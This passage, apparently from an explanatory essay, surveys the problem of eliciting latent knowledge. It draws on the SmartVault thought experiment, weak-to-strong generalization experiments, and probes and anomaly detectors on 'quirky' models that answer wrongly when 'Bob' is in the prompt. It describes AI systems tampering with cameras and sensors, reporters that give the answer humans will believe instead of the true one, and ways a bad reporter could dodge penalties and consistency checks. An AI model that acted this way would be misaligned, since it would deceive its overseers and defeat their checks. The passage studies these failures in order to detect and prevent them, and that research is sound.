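| Step 1 | The robber puts up a fake screen | The robber compromises the camera so that no clue can appear |
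| Step 2 | The robber takes the diamond | The robber decides whether to take the diamond |
| Step 3 | The screen rips, and the log reads "missing" | The log reads "present" |
| Earliest step at which the truth is clear | 2 | 2 |
| Earliest step at which the record is clear | 3 | 1 |

If the robber in the second case decides not to steal, the log is right, so the scene could appear in a training set with no wrong labels. The record predictor would then give the correct answer one step earlier than the direct translator.

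Adding many thefts that come to light late might not outweigh such scenes. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that answers "present" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. In the added scenes, such a reporter could answer "missing" as soon as the predictor has computed a theft that someone might discover. It would never need to read further than the direct translator does, and it would sometimes stop sooner. Searching for shortcuts takes extra computation, but this is worthwhile if the predictor is so large that each further step takes a lot of computation. After training, the reporter would answer "present" for every theft by a robber who had first prevented detection.

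Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, so it should give gibberish if the predictor changes. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many predictors and would incur the penalty. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, even if the predictor does an enormous amount of computation, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws would.

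Developers could also compare answers across scenes. A reporter that describes tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see is probably simulating a person. However, a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues call this objection far from watertight, since looking consistent across many unknown scenes might take more work than answering honestly. In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method solves ELK in the worst case.

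### Whether truth is simpler than a good score

A year later, Christiano and Collin Burns discussed the same question for language models. Burns had argued that a very capable model would represent whether a statement is true, because this helps it predict text. Christiano largely agreed, but he thought the argument left out how hard the representation would be to read. He considered the main hypothesis to be that "report the truth" is a simpler policy than "minimize loss", in which a reporter uses everything it knows to give whatever answer scores best. When answers are scored against records, the "minimize loss" policy is the record predictor.

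Christiano did not find Burns's argument for this very convincing, but he thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least until some time after models surpass people. If a network represents truth as a single direction in its activations, reading truth from that direction would be much simpler than almost any of the ways of cheating in the ELK report. He was most worried about knowledge that a model never connects to language, particularly once training no longer keeps its beliefs close to what people write. He wanted tests on systems such as Go programs, which learn from playing a game rather than from true sentences.

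Burns replied that he expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. He guessed that Christiano's confidence might be 60% and put his own at 75–80%. Their views were closer than these figures suggest, because most of Burns's figure covered cases where developers might first have to modify the model, for example with a suitable prompt. Neither figure came from an experiment, and both men thought the question needed testing.

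### Students of weaker supervisors

Burns later worked on such a test at OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examined what a strong model learns from a weaker one's mistakes. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions, some of which it got wrong. They trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels and another on correct answers. The second copy showed how well the larger model could do when its training answers were correct.

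They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the large model could get 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor also gets 60%, so it has recovered none of the gap.

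The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Students trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it.

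The students did copy some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must be copying at least half of the wrong labels. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to imitate the supervisor. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

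They then added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate.

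This gives some hope that training favours truth, because the students did not fully copy their supervisors' errors even though the labels rewarded copying. It may also be that small models' mistakes are hard for large models to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this by making the errors easier or harder to imitate. They took one model's activations for a set of science questions and trained simple supervisors on only some of the numbers in those activations. The students used all of the numbers, so they could reproduce a supervisor's answers exactly.

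| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own errors, which the student can reproduce | Hardly better than the supervisor |
| The same number of errors, placed at random | Much more accurate than the labels |
| The supervisor's own errors plus random ones | About as accurate as the supervisor without the random errors |

A resolver that makes both random and systematic mistakes would correspond to the last row. A student can average out the random mistakes, but it then learns how the resolver usually answers, including the systematic mistakes.

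A student model that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the correct answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct answers on the original model's activations was 72% accurate. After the model had trained on the weak supervisor's labels, a new probe reached 78%, while training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Learning from partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. This supports looking for candidate features instead of trusting the model's output, though the developers of a real system would have to find the right feature without a full set of correct answers.

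Later work supports the main effect but not all of the improvements. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found the effect on 21 language datasets with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of its attempts to improve the result failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on a student's errors. In these bounds, the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The paper likewise advises against training for too long, because the student then overfits the weak labels.

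### How a supervisor's error differs from a wrong record

A weak supervisor makes systematic labeling errors, as does an inspector who can't tell a fake diamond from a real one. In both cases, the model being trained may be capable of more accurate answers than the labels. The experiments therefore give some idea of what happens when developers score a capable model against an unreliable record.

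However, the supervisor is wrong because it lacks ability, and nothing in the question is designed to mislead it. A log entry, by contrast, can be wrong because of something that only the predictor understands, such as an attack on the camera that uses unfamiliar physics. The predictor has to model the attack to forecast the footage, so it may predict the resulting mistake almost perfectly. The vault is therefore closer to the experiment in which students could reproduce the errors and learned little else.

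Burns and colleagues make a similar point about people. Models trained on human text get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, whereas nobody had trained the large models in their experiments to imitate small ones. They also worried that the training text already contained the right kind of answer, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. In a separate test, they used a vision model pretrained without any image labels. Its supervisor identified 56.6% of images correctly. The vision model reached 64.2% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered about 42% of the gap, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier training on human answers.

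When truth and record agree, the labels contain no mistakes. The closest of these experiments to this case trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy questions often did well on questions of all difficulties. These results show that correct labels on easy problems don't always bring out a model's full ability, but a wrong chess move isn't evidence that the model was predicting someone else's answer.

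### Models that err for Bob

Mallen and colleagues got closer to that question with their "quirky" models, which make a particular mistake when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice". In addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 datasets.

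The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations in Alice's prompts. In these prompts the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn either one and get the same training score. The correct answer and the output differ in Bob's prompts, much as truth and record do after a hidden theft.

Most probes followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score was the chance that a probe rated a randomly chosen true example above a false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and the best transferred probe scored 0.79. The average recovery varied with the method:

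| Probe and training data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between average activations, same pairs and questions | 72% |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, all questions, including Bob's | 15% |

CCS, the consistency method, needs almost no labels, so it can use questions that nobody can answer, but it performed much worse when it did. It was also sensitive to wording. On one model, its recovery fell from 67% to about zero when the prompts came in many styles. These results suggest that consistency alone won't reliably find what the model knows, but they support using a few trustworthy labels to find it.

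The results also depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was almost as informative as the best one. If the best layer scored 0.90 on Alice's questions, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. Christiano and colleagues had compared their downstream penalty to preferring earlier layers, so the result is some evidence that the penalty can work when nobody is trying to defeat it.

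The truth was easy to find partly because training on Bob's mistakes left it in place. The base models had already learned the correct answers, and most of the experiments changed only a small set of added weights. Adjusting all the weights lowered the best method's recovery from 76% to 69% on the models compared. A predictor trained from the start on misleading records might never form as clear a representation of the truth. However, recovery increased with the capability of the base model, whereas one would expect it to fall if knowledge became harder to read as models improved.

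Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped answering truthfully. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's answers.

Bob's name can't explain all of the detectors' success, because they did worse on datasets that included the name but where the model had barely learned his mistakes. On one such set of science questions, one of the best detectors scored only 0.75. The result is limited, though, because none of the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' 2025 tests worked across all the quirky models and tasks. Bob's mistakes were also fixed in advance, whereas a search for reassuring footage could select tampering that happens to look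 normal to the detector.

### When there is no true answer to read

All these methods need the predictor to represent the truth, but a predictor trained only on observations may stop doing so once someone has captured its sensors. The plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have shown if the AI had done nothing makes the predictor forecast the movements of an imaginary diamond. The real diamond no longer affects the footage, and the plan never undoes the tampering. An efficient predictor could therefore reuse its one variable for "the diamond" to track the imaginary one. A direct translator would read that variable and answer "yes", wherever the real diamond was.

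Nobody has shown that predictors are likely to work this way, but the design is possible and saves computation, which is enough for a worst-case argument. The predictor can reuse the variable safely only if it has inferred that the sensors will stay captured, so asking "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" might get an honest "yes" even when a question about the diamond doesn't get an honest answer.

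That question may also fail if the AI's plan is to build another AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the new AI will do, but it can predict that the footage will look normal, much as someone playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose but not which moves he will make. The predictor may therefore never determine whether the new AI captures the sensors. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates something capable of tampering, and other plans may require yet another question.

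One reply is that ELK is meant only to reveal what the AI knows, and an AI can't carry out a theft using knowledge it lacks. This is reassuring if the same system predicts and plans. In the SmartVault, however, a separate search chooses the actions, so the search could contain information about its plan that is missing from the predictor. Sharing most of the network between the planner and the predictor, or giving the reporter access to both, might remove this gap.

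Later records can also reward a predictor for tracking the diamond, provided they sometimes expose thefts. Suppose half of the captured vaults lose their diamonds, and 2% of the stolen diamonds later turn up for sale. A predictor that correctly tracks the diamonds assigns a sale probability of 0.02 to each empty vault and 0 to the rest. A predictor that doesn't track them assigns 0.01 to every vault, and its expected Brier loss is only 0.0001 higher per vault. If half of the stolen diamonds turned up, the difference would be 0.0625. If none did, and nothing else depended on where the diamonds were, tracking them would not improve the predictor's score.
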